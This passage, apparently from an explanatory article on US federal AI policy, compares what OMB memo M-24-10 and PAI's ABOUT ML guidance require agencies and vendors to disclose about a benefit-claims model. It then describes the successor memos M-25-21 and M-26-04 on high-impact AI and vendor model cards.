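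Much less would reach the public. The agency would have to publish a plain-language entry in its inventory and tell people who used the service about the AI. It would have to notify claimants when the system led to a refusal, explain how to contact the agency and, where applicable, inform them of their right to appeal. If its Chief AI Officer waived a practice, the agency would normally publish a summary. But M-24-10 did not generally require the agency to publish the impact assessment, the test results or the vendor's model card. A claimant could learn that a model had contributed to a refusal and still have no access to the record showing that the model was trained on doubtful decisions.

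If the agency used the model solely to detect fraud, the model would still be presumed to be rights-impacting, but the agency would not have to let claimants opt out and could consult representative groups instead of the people it was investigating.

ABOUT ML covers the vendor's early choices more closely than M-24-10 does, but it is voluntary guidance from PAI and could not impose consequences as the memo did. Under M-24-10, an agency that could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination had to stop using the model for its decisions, consistent with applicable law. PAI's overview acknowledges that there is no consensus on which documentation practices work best.

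### What replaced M-24-10

OMB replaced the 2024 memo with M-25-21 in April 2025, four months after the deadline for the minimum practices. The new memo merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI". The minimum practices for that category still include impact assessments, testing before deployment and continuing monitoring, and they can still be waived.

OMB brought back vendor documentation in M-26-04, its December 2025 memo on buying large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Agencies are to seek documents from vendors that include an acceptable use policy; model, system, or data cards; and resources for users. This gives cards a firmer place in procurement than they had under M-24-10, but for a narrower class of AI. M-26-04 would not cover a conventional statistical model that scored benefit claims, like the one in the example.
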